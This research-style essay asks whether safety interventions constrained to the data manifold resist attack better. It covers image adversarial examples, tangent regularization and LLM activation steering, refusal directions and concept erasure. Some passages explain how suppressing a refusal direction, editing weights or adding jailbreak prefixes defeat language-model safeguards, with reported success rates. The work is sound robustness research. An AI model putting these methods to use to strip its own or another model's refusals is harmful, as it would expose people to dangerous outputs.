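# Are safety interventions that respect the data manifold harder or easier to attack?

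## The question, the geometry and the kinds of attacker

In machine learning, the data manifold is the lower-dimensional region of input space near which natural data lie. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. A neural network is a program built from successive layers of arithmetic, whose settings (the weights) come from training. Each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In a language model, it computes one for every token (a word or piece of a word). Natural inputs produce activations in only part of the available space, and that part is the layer's activation manifold.

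Several safety methods work directly on these vectors, by pushing them so that a model refuses dangerous requests, deleting an attribute from them, or reading them for signs of harm. A manifold-constrained intervention limits the change or the reading to an estimate of the manifold, or to the directions that run along it, while an unconstrained intervention may use any direction in activation space. People usually add the constraint to do less damage to the model's other behavior. Whether it also makes the method harder to attack is a separate question with three plausible answers.

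Constraining an intervention to the data manifold might remove directions that an attacker could use, because an unconstrained method depends on directions that natural data never activate and that nobody has checked. It might also leave the model open to attacks that move off the manifold, since a method that acts only along the manifold does nothing about them. Or it might lead attackers who can no longer use strange activations to look for harmful requests whose activations seem ordinary. More than one of these could be true, and which ones are may well depend on what the attacker controls.

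### The manifold hypothesis and intrinsic dimension

When a camera moves around a chair, nearly every pixel changes, but a few numbers (the camera's position, the lighting) account for all of the change. The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data, like these images, tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives the examples of speech sounds and images of objects under changing light and camera views. In the formal version in the survey *Manifold learning* (2023), data points with D coordinates come from a probability distribution supported on, or close to, a manifold of d dimensions, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Statisticians can test the assumption in principle, but the existing tests need the manifold's dimension, its volume and a measure of how sharply it bends, which researchers seldom have.

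The usual statement for activations is looser. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that inputs a model handles stably produce activations within a distance ε of the manifold with probability at least 1 − δ. This allows some activations to lie farther away, and an attacker will look for inputs that produce them.

To estimate the intrinsic dimension, researchers look at distances between neighbouring points. Double the radius around a point on a line and the number of neighbours inside it doubles; on a plane it quadruples; in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2 to the power d. In high dimensions, then, most neighbours sit at nearly the same distance. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, which *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out, turns this into a formula. For each of n points, let μ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour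 divided by the distance to the nearest:

estimated dimension = n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ)

An average logarithm of 0.5 gives an estimate of 2 and means that the second neighbour is typically about 65 per cent further away than the first. An average of 0.05, a gap of about 5 per cent, gives an estimate of 20.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues used a related formula with 3 to 20 neighbours in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). They estimated 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, and 7 to 13 for handwritten digits. They also tested the method on images whose dimension they could control. When they froze all but 10 of an image generator's 128 input numbers, the estimates settled around 10. These results give reasonable support to the claim that image data has low dimension.

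The evidence for activations is weaker. Estimates of their intrinsic dimension typically rise through a network's early layers and fall later on. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true dimension cannot follow this pattern, because nearly all network layers stretch distances by at most a bounded factor, and no such map can raise the dimension of its input. They argue that the estimates reflect how evenly the variation spreads over linear directions. For language models, they add that finite prompts of discrete tokens yield only a countable set of activations, whose exact dimension is zero.

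Strictly speaking, then, a language model's activation manifold is a cloud of separate points that looks thin at the scale on which researchers examine it. The constrained methods can still work, because they mostly depend only on how nearby activations differ. But "staying on the manifold" always means staying near an estimate of it, fitted to a finite sample of natural text, and an attacker can exploit the places where the estimate is wrong.

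### Directions along the manifold and off it

A tangent direction is one in which a point can move slightly and stay on the manifold. A normal direction is at right angles to the manifold and leads off it. In a space with D coordinates, a d-dimensional manifold has d independent tangent directions and D − d independent normal directions at each point.

Suppose the whole space is a flat sheet of paper and the manifold is its horizontal axis. An attacker shifts a point by (0.3, 0.4), so the tangent part of the shift is 0.3 and the normal part is 0.4. The shift has length 0.5, and the normal part accounts for 64 per cent of the squared length (0.16 out of 0.25). Projecting the shift onto the tangent direction removes the normal part and leaves (0.3, 0).

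In real activation spaces, directions off the manifold outnumber directions along it by far more than this. With 4,096 coordinates and, say, 40 tangent directions, a shift in a random direction has on average just under 1 per cent of its squared length along the manifold. But attackers do not choose directions at random. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found that ordinary attacks on image classifiers leave the manifold almost at right angles, but that attacks confined to it can also succeed.

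Manifolds also bend, so following a tangent direction stays close to the manifold only for short steps. From a point on a circle of radius 1, a tangent step of 0.1 ends 0.005 outside the circle, and a step of 1 ends 0.41 outside. The tangent directions have to be estimated, commonly by local principal component analysis, which takes the natural activations nearest to a point, subtracts their mean, and keeps the few directions in which they vary most. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on a toy network with 16-dimensional activations, small enough to work out the true structure. The estimates were noisy because the neighbours came from different pieces of the manifold. Carrying tangent directions forward from the network's input layer worked much better. Large models have no known ground truth to check against, so a "tangent" projection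 there presumably lets through some movement normal to the manifold and blocks some movement along it.

### Steering, erasing and probing

Steering changes activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. In the simplest form an engineer adds a fixed vector, so that an activation h becomes h + λr, where r is a direction and λ sets the strength. For safety the best-known choice of r is the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and subtracted one average from the other:

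r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

They computed this for every layer and several token positions, then kept the candidate that worked best on held-out prompts. In 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, adding r induced refusals of harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Suppressing r made the models answer harmful requests. Defenders and attackers can therefore use the same vector. The formula doesn't keep h + λr on the manifold, so the result can be an activation that no natural input would produce. Experiments in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) suggest that it may even fall outside the reachable set, which contains every internal state that some text prompt, natural or not, can produce. Xu and colleagues found that output quality peaks near zero strength and declines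 as steering grows in either direction, which they attribute mainly to activations leaving the manifold. The effect of steering also varies with the concept, the prompt template and the layer, according to earlier work reviewed in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026).

Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen attribute, such as gender or toxicity, from them. Researchers measure leakage by training a fresh classifier on the edited activations and seeing how much of the attribute it recovers. They also measure surgicality, which is how well other attributes survive the edit. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) hypothesizes that, among edits with the same effect on the target attribute, those that stay on the manifold preserve other attributes better. This hypothesis does not cover attempts to recover the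 erased attribute.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read an attribute from activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. On the sheet of paper, where natural points all lie on the horizontal axis, a probe with weights (1, 0) and a probe with weights (1, 5) give identical scores on every natural point because the second coordinate is always zero. Natural test data therefore can't distinguish them. On the shifted point (0.3, 0.4), however, they give 0.3 and 2.3. An attacker can change the second probe's score at will by moving the point vertically. The first probe, which respects the manifold, gives the same score wherever the point moves vertically, so this attack doesn't work on it, but it also can't detect the movement if it changes what the network does next. This example illustrates the first two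 answers to the question.

### Four ways to respect the manifold

Researchers mean different things by a manifold constraint. Avitan and colleagues use local tangent projection. Their method takes the direction in which an edit would most reduce the target attribute, keeps only the component along the estimated tangent directions, and caps the step at a fraction of the average distance to the neighbouring natural activations. The cap is needed because the manifold bends, so a long step along a tangent can leave it.

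Other methods leave activations unchanged if they lie in the span of benign data, which is the set of all weighted sums of benign activations. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed steering vector with Δh, a matrix Δ multiplied by the current activation. They build Δ to send benign activations to zero or nearly zero, then fit it to return the refusal direction on malicious prompts. This is close to the reverse of tangent projection. Given the shift (0.3, 0.4), a tangent projection keeps the 0.3 and discards the 0.4, whereas a matrix that ignores the horizontal axis responds only to the 0.4. The span is also much bigger than the manifold, just as a circle has one dimension but spans a plane.

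It follows from the algebra that a harmful prompt whose activation falls inside the benign span receives no steering. Whether real attacks end up there has to be tested, and *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) provides weak evidence that they might. In one layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, harmful queries with a jailbreak prefix (text that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse) had activations markedly closer to those of harmless queries. The evidence is a two-dimensional picture of a space with thousands of dimensions, so it shows that the activations move toward the harmless ones but not how much of each remains outside the span.

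A third approach trains a generative model on activations and uses it to pull stray ones back towards the manifold. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, on one billion activations. After steering, they add noise to the activation and let the diffusion model clean it up. This made the text more fluent at the same steering effect, but more fluent text doesn't show that the method is robust to attack. They also steered towards an "evil" persona, and the correction let them push it harder at equal fluency. Anyone able to edit activations could use the same correction to make harmful steering work better.

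The last approach measures how far an activation or input lies from nearby natural examples, without moving it. A defender can treat a large distance as suspicious, or use the distance to limit how far an edit may go. Stutz and colleagues measured distance from the manifold this way on handwritten characters, with 50 neighbours per image.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker with text access can only write prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes a narrow version of this attacker, who submits a single prompt, sees the response, and knows nothing about the weights or the safety filters. The benchmark leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns, so a good score is weak evidence of robustness to a persistent adversary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text attackers who see only the output, those who also see the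 model's scores for each possible token, and those who see everything inside the model, including gradients. All of them still have to attack through a prompt, and the activations that prompt causes belong to the reachable set.

An attacker with access to activations can insert any vector, including along normal directions that no sentence could exploit. A constraint could therefore matter a great deal against this attacker and hardly at all against one limited to text, or the other way round. The two threats seem related, though. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some attacks on weights or activations correlates with the success of held-out input attacks.

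An attacker with the weights can also change the model that produces the manifold, or delete a steering step that the developer added. Arditi and colleagues showed that a small permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as suppressing the refusal direction at every step. The edit's attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, was 79 per cent on Qwen 7B. On Llama-2 7B it was 23 per cent with the model's standing safety instructions and 80 per cent without them, and an attacker with the weights can leave those instructions out.

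*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 openly available models against nine attacks on weights and internal representations. For every model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, the worst attack produced a harmful compliance score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The geometry of a safety method may not matter against an attacker who can alter a model's weights or internal representations.

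### What a fair test needs

The attack has to be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two defences against instructions hidden in outside text let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones. Stopping a standard list of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a constrained method is robust, especially if the people who wrote the jailbreaks didn't know about the method.

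Two defences must also leave the model equally useful when they are compared, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly robust. Hossain and colleagues guard against the reverse problem, attacks that wreck the model along with its safeguards, by counting only attacks that lower its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most 10 per cent. For defences, suppose that at equal strength the constrained version lowers accuracy by 1 per cent and the unconstrained version by 8 per cent. Evaluators should then strengthen the constrained version until it also lowers accuracy by 8 per cent, and compare attack success rates at that point. Otherwise the test mixes up the effect of the geometry with the effect of steering strength.

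Finally, the constrained method needs to be compared with the same procedure without the projection. Avitan and colleagues made this comparison for erasure, measuring leakage and surgicality. A new classifier trained to detect the erased attribute is a mild adversary, but it cannot choose the inputs. No published study appears to have tested constrained and unconstrained versions of one safety method against the same adaptive attack at equal usefulness, so any answer has to come from experiments that each lack at least one of these elements.

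## Image classifiers: attacks that stay on the data manifold and attacks that leave it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would still get it right. Researchers noticed in 2013 that such inputs lie very close to ordinary images, and a popular explanation was that they lie off the data manifold. Networks are trained only on natural images, so their behaviour off the manifold is more or less accidental. If that were the whole explanation, a defence could work by keeping inputs on the manifold. Few researchers tested this explanation over the next several years. According to Stutz and colleagues, only one earlier group had supported it with experiments, while another had found adversarial examples on the manifold of a toy dataset.

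### Testing the idea on a known manifold

To check whether an image has left the manifold, you need to know where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues therefore made a dataset, FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. They knew its manifold exactly because they had written the procedure that generates the images. For handwritten characters, clothes and faces, they approximated the manifold by training a separate generative model for each class. Each model has an encoder that compresses an image to a short list of numbers (its latent code) and a decoder that turns such a code back into an image.

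The ordinary attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack instead changed the image's latent code and then decoded it. Each class had its own decoder, so an altered 8 was supposed to remain an 8.

One of their four claims is that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. For 4,377 such examples on FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved the image straight off the manifold. The result was much the same for 3,837 examples on handwritten characters. This happens because a well-trained classifier makes almost no error anywhere on the nearby manifold. Its error therefore hardly changes along the manifold, so the direction in which the error rises fastest has to point away from it.

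The right angle is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because even a random change would be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The handwritten characters have 784 pixels and the estimated manifold around each had at most 50 dimensions, so a random change would move a character off the manifold by about 97 per cent of the change's length.

They also claimed that adversarial examples exist on the manifold. These were much harder to find and looked like meaningful edits, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. Both the generative model and the examples were poor on faces.

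The other two claims are about the effect of more training data. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, so the researchers concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are just ordinary mistakes. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, and in one type of network it stayed near 100 per cent regardless of test error. The exception was adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. On FONTS, this needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy.

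More training data helps against attacks that stay on the manifold but does little against attacks that leave it. Even on the manifold, a low test error doesn't guarantee safety, because test error measures how often the classifier gets a random natural image wrong, while an attacker searches for the images it gets wrong. A classifier can be right 99 per cent of the time even if nearly every image has a misclassified image close to it on the manifold.

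### Where on-manifold attacks did better

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) give an example of this in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. Like Stutz and colleagues, they attacked through the latent code of a generative model, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier still got right, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

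| Classifier | No attack | Ordinary attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones. For classifiers with standard training, this is true only on CIFAR-10, and only by two percentage points. For classifiers with adversarial training, it is true on every dataset and by a wide margin. The adversarially trained digit classifier withstood almost every ordinary attack but failed against most on-manifold ones.

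However, the two attacks didn't have the same budget. A small step in the latent code can change the picture a lot, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be far from the original. They therefore ran a second test with equal budgets in pixel space. They ranked all 3,072 directions of CIFAR-10 images by how much the training images of a class vary along them, and let the attacker use only the 500 with the most variation or the 500 with the least. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent with the high-variation directions, 22 per cent with the low-variation ones, and about 5 per cent with all directions.

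At first sight, their own theory suggests the opposite. In their mathematical model, each class is a Gaussian cloud, and moving a distance δ from the centre along a direction with variance λ adds δ²/2λ to the loss. A move of 0.1 adds 0.005 if the variance is 1 and 50 if the variance is 0.0001. If the data has no variation in some direction, the added loss is infinite. An attacker who only wants to raise the loss will therefore leave the manifold, and adversarial training will mostly train against attacks that do so. This prediction fits the table quite well.

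### Where off-manifold attacks did better

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation for why an attacker can change a classifier's answer by moving an image only a short distance. In their simplified picture, all natural images lie on a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with cats and guacamole in different patches. In small simulations, they found that the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's answer changes) settles almost flat against the sheet early in training, rather than forming vertical walls between the patches. It then develops shallow dimples, passing just below the patches of one class and just above those of the other. Every cat is then a tiny vertical step from the region for guacamole, although real pictures of guacamole are far away along the sheet.

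Nobody can see the boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions, so for real images they measured how far an attack had to move an image to cross it. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and restricted attacks to directions along it or off it. Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions had to go only 1 to 3 per cent further than unrestricted ones. Attacks restricted to the manifold had to go 3.6 times as far on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. The on-manifold changes also made visual sense. For example, when an attack pushed an image of a plane towards the class "bird", the wings got shorter.

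### Why the results disagree

The number of directions available to the attacker explains much of the disagreement. If a classifier's score changes linearly near an image and is equally sensitive to all n directions, an attacker limited to k of them has to move the image √(n/k) times as far as one who can use them all. The autoencoders had 16 dimensions out of 784 for MNIST, 128 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 out of 150,528 for ImageNet, which gives ratios of 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. The measured ratios of 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7 are in the same range, so a tangent direction is about as useful to an attacker as a normal one, and more useful on MNIST. Off-manifold attacks need smaller changes in Shamir and colleagues' experiment mainly because they can use many more directions. When Xiao and colleagues allowed both kinds of attack 500 directions, off-manifold attacks no longer had an advantage.

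Xiao and colleagues also defined the manifold very broadly, counting 500 directions as "on-manifold". Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 intrinsic dimensions. By that estimate, most of the 500 directions at any single image lead off the manifold, and Stutz and colleagues would probably have classed many of Xiao and colleagues' attacks as off-manifold.

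The autoencoders have a different weakness, inaccurate reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report that the rebuilt image was on average 7.9 units from the original, while an unrestricted attack had to move the original only about 0.3 units. With errors that large, we can use the autoencoders to estimate roughly which way the manifold runs, but not to determine whether a particular adversarial example lies on it.

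The answer also depends on how a small change is defined. A limit on each pixel, as in Stutz and colleagues' main experiments, lets the attacker alter the whole background, which is constant in natural images of characters, while a limit on the latent code lets the attacker redraw the character. Stutz and colleagues repeated their tests with a limit on the total length of the change and again found that ordinary attacks left the manifold, so that result, at least, doesn't depend on the per-pixel limit.

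### Slow learning in the directions that matter

These experiments don't explain why a network that makes almost no errors on natural images is so easily fooled by inputs near them. Part of the reason may be the input dimensions that natural images don't use. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proves, for small two-layer networks, that such unused dimensions make a normally trained model easier to attack without affecting its accuracy on natural data.

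In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) add an explanation based on unfinished training. Unlike Stutz and colleagues, they call a direction on-manifold if natural data varies a lot along it, and off-manifold if the data varies only a little.

An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), uses the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and is enough to classify most cases, but a hummingbird can have shorter wings than a large insect. To separate the classes completely, the classifier also has to learn a feature that varies little, such as whether the animal has a beak.

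Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns that second feature very slowly. It uses the same step size in every direction, and that size must be small enough for the direction where the loss curves most sharply, which is the one with the most variation. For simple linear models, Haldar and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed to learn the low-variation feature grows with (σ₁/σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the high- and low-variation features. If wing length has 100 times the standard deviation of the beak feature, learning the beak feature takes on the order of 10,000 times as many steps.

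The loss falls quickly to a level set by the overlap between the classes, roughly 0.07 if the overlap is 10 per cent, then falls more slowly. There would be no slow phase if wing length separated the classes perfectly. When the slow phase begins, the classifier may get every training image right, but it relies too much on wing length and its boundary passes too close to some of the images.

It follows that longer training should make a network more robust even after its test accuracy has stopped improving, and so should second-order optimisation, which adjusts the step size to the curvature in each direction. Both predictions held in the experiments. With up to 1,000 passes through the data and a second-order method, digit classifiers resisted about 80 per cent of attacks that could change each pixel by 0.3, compared with 3.5 per cent reported in earlier work for standard training. On CIFAR-10,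 classifiers trained for 4,000 passes with an ordinary optimiser resisted about 60 per cent of attacks limited to a much smaller change of 8/255 per pixel, where standard training usually gives zero. Networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each layer's values during training, did not become more robust. Haldar and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation steers training towards a boundary equally far from all the examples, instead of one that keeps the closest examples as far away as possible.

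The CIFAR-10 result may overstate the network's robustness. Haldar and colleagues used a single attack, which follows the gradient of the training loss. After thousands of training passes, that loss is almost zero and its gradient may be too weak to guide an attack, so the attack could have missed adversarial examples that exist. An adaptive attack would show whether it did. For comparison, after years of work on adversarial training, one of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied resisted about 71 per cent of a stronger set of attacks.

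The bird example is relevant to manifold-constrained defences even if the measured effects turn out to be smaller. A defence that keeps only the main directions of variation discards information about the beak. Haldar and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which compressing the data this way failed to make classifiers robust. A safety method could have the same problem if the feature that separates harmful from harmless inputs varies little in natural data.

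### How much space a network gives to a class

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the problem from the network's side. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, say "cat", as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90 per cent confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the image until the network's confidence passes that threshold. Then they measure how many dimensions the samples fill. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

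dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over five directions, the ratio is 5.

Natural images of one CIFAR-10 class score about 10, while the images that a standard network confidently puts in that class score about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet, natural images score about 20 and the images the network confidently classifies score more than 130,000. The score for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, was more than 135,000, and it was just as high for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Nearly all of the sampled images look like static.

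A region with that many dimensions comes close to every image. In a simplified model where the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, its expected squared distance from a random image is about (D − d)/6, plus a term for images that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge. For CIFAR-10, this squared distance falls from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one that uses every dimension, compared with 512 between two random images. Across 18 networks of varying robustness, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best still had around 250 dimensions. Some samples looked like a horse or a dog, but only in the most robust networks and only for the classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions.

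The distance and dimension measurements are less independent than they seem. Each sample starts as noise and moves only until the network is confident, so if the region is nearby, the samples hardly move and stay almost as spread out as the noise. Both measurements then reflect the fact that inputs the network confidently classifies as "cat" lie close to any starting point. The comparison between networks doesn't show cause and effect either, since adversarial training could shrink the region and improve robustness separately. But having such inputs close to any starting point is enough to cause trouble for a defence that guards a thin region.

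Even if a defence makes a classifier perfect on a 20-dimensional manifold, about 3,050 directions lead off the manifold at every image, and some of them soon reach regions where the classifier is confident in a wrong class. The defence therefore has to handle inputs off the manifold, for example by rejecting them or moving them back onto it (purification). If it uses a neural network to detect natural inputs, the set that network accepts may be just as oversized as the set another network accepts as cats.

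### From images to text

These attackers most closely resemble someone who can edit a language model's activations. If an attacker has that access, the image results give direct reason to worry about methods that act only along the activation manifold.

Unlike an attacker who perturbs images, one who writes prompts can't make arbitrarily small changes to the input, because tokens are discrete. A dangerous activation may lie very close to a natural one even though no prompt can produce it, so a short distance in activation space is weak evidence of what such an attacker can do. But discrete inputs don't guarantee safety. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences lead a model to produce it with high probability, and they point out that attackers can use such sequences.

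The requirement that changes be small also mostly disappears. An image attacker usually wants a change that nobody notices, but someone writing a jailbreak can replace the whole prompt. On-manifold attacks on images had to go about six times as far, but that matters less for jailbreaks.

The link between on-manifold attacks and ordinary mistakes probably carries over to language models. A harmful request in unusual but natural wording is still harmful, just as an 8 without its tail is still an 8, and a model that answers it has failed to generalise from its safety training. In *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues apply the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold examples to both vision and language models. They argue that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training on on-manifold ones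 improves generalisation. More varied safety data should therefore make natural-sounding jailbreaks rarer. But a low failure rate on a test set won't rule them out, because an attacker can search for the remaining failures, as happened with the digit classifier despite its 98.8 per cent accuracy.

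## Training a model to be stable along the manifold or across it

A developer can make a model less sensitive to small input changes by penalizing it during training whenever such a change alters the output. The penalty can cover changes along the data manifold, changes that leave it, or both. Tangent propagation, a 1990s method meant to improve accuracy rather than security, covers only changes along the manifold. A two-dimensional example shows that it does little against an attacker who leaves the manifold.

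### Tangent propagation

Suppose a classifier f should give the same answer when someone rotates a photograph slightly. Let s(x, α) be the image x rotated by an angle α, so that s(x, 0) = x. As the rotation begins, the image moves in the direction

v = ∂s(x, α)/∂α at α = 0

This is a tangent direction, because a slightly rotated photograph is still a natural photograph. By the chain rule, the classifier's output begins to change at the rate J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. If rotation shouldn't matter, this rate should be zero. Simard and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the usual training loss:

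penalty = sum of ‖J(x)v‖² over all training images x and all chosen tangent directions v

They took the directions from slight rotations and translations, as Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher recount in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017). But photographs vary in many other ways, most of which have no simple formula.

The manifold tangent classifier of Rifai and colleagues (2011) learns the manifold's tangent directions from data. It uses a contractive autoencoder, whose training penalizes the compressed code for being sensitive to changes in the input in any direction. The code must still differ between training images, or the network couldn't reconstruct them. The input directions to which the code stays most sensitive are therefore estimates of the tangent directions.

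Kumar and colleagues estimated the tangent directions with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. A small change to one number in the generator's latent code moves the image along the manifold. To find the tangent directions at a real photograph, they also needed an encoder to recover the photograph's latent code. Their first encoders often recovered the code of an image from a different class, so they changed the training to make this rarer. They kept only the 10 dominant directions at each image. They then picked one of these directions, v, at random each time and penalised the difference between f(x + v) and f(x), which avoided computing derivatives.

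Training for stability along the manifold helps most when few examples have labels. If the classifier is constant along the manifold, one labelled image determines the classification of its neighbours. This assumes that different classes lie on separate manifolds, as Ghosh and Thiery (2021) point out in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*. Requests to a language model may not be separated this way. A chain of small rewordings can lead from a harmless question about chemistry to a dangerous one, and the model's answer has to change somewhere along it.

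### A steep slope at zero penalty

Suppose all natural data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and a classifier computes the score

f(x, y) = g(x) + 50y

A positive score means class A and a negative one means class B. Near the class A data, g is flat and equal to 1. The only tangent direction is horizontal, and the derivative of f in that direction is zero, so the tangent penalty is also zero. But a step of −0.03 in y changes the score from 1 to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the classifier wrongly predicts class B.

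Further training on natural data cannot fix this. Every training example has y = 0, so the weight of 50 affects neither the classification loss nor the tangent penalty, and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. Unused dimensions like this one also make the small networks vulnerable in the proof in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*.

The tangent penalty offers some protection against an attacker who stays on the manifold. It keeps g flat around each example, so the attacker has to go further along the axis before the score changes. But with real images, the penalty protects only the directions in the estimate, and 10 directions is well below Pope and colleagues' estimates of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension.

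A penalty on every direction would add 50² = 2,500 to the loss at each example, and training would bring the weight down. If the weight fell from 50 to 5, the attacker would need a step of more than 0.2 to reach class B, instead of 0.02. Kumar and colleagues describe a penalty like this, which they approximate by adding random noise to the image and comparing the model's outputs with and without it. Ghosh and Thiery expect such noise to work poorly for improving accuracy when labels are few, because it ignores the shape of the manifold. It spreads the label to points that no natural image occupies, though those points matter a good deal to a defender.

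### Penalties on both parts

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, penalise movement along the manifold and movement off it separately. They assume that the right answer varies smoothly along the manifold, and that real observations sit slightly off it because of noise. Their method looks for the worst small step of each kind rather than a random one:

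tangent term = largest change in the predicted probabilities for any tangent step of length at most ε

normal term = the same for any step at right angles to the tangent directions

In the example, with ε = 0.03, the tangent term is zero and the normal term captures the whole 1.5 drop in the score. Each term has its own weight, so a developer can require strict stability off the manifold and allow more change along it, where the answer sometimes should change. An ordinary worst-case penalty treats all directions alike, which Yu and colleagues argue can restrict the classifier too much.

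In practice the separation is rougher than the definitions suggest. Finding a step at right angles to every tangent direction took too much computation, so Yu and colleagues only discourage the normal step from pointing along the single worst tangent step. It can still run partly along the other tangent directions. They report better accuracy than earlier methods for learning from few labels, which was their goal, but that accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier would resist adversarial perturbations larger than ε.

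*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) modifies adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. Yi, Lai and Li argue that adversarial examples with a large normal component cause this loss by distorting the decision boundary. Before training the classifier, their method, TART, uses an autoencoder to estimate the tangent directions at each training image. During training, it generates an adversarial example for every image in a batch and measures how much of each change runs along the tangent directions. The classifier then trains on the adversarial examples for the half of the batch with the larger tangent components, and on the original images for the other half.

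Yi and colleagues report that TART consistently raised clean accuracy without reducing robustness, and that it took 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training. Some of the accuracy gain may be unrelated to geometry, because replacing any half of the adversarial examples with clean images would probably raise clean accuracy. Comparing TART with training that replaces a random half would test this.

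The adversarial changes in the examples TART keeps still point mostly off the manifold, so TART is not on-manifold training. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Yi and colleagues measured the angle between each adversarial change and the tangent space. The angles ranged from 57 to 81 degrees, with a mean of 74. At 74 degrees, 92 per cent of the squared length of the change is normal to the manifold, and even at 57 degrees it is 70 per cent. This large normal component may be why robustness survives.

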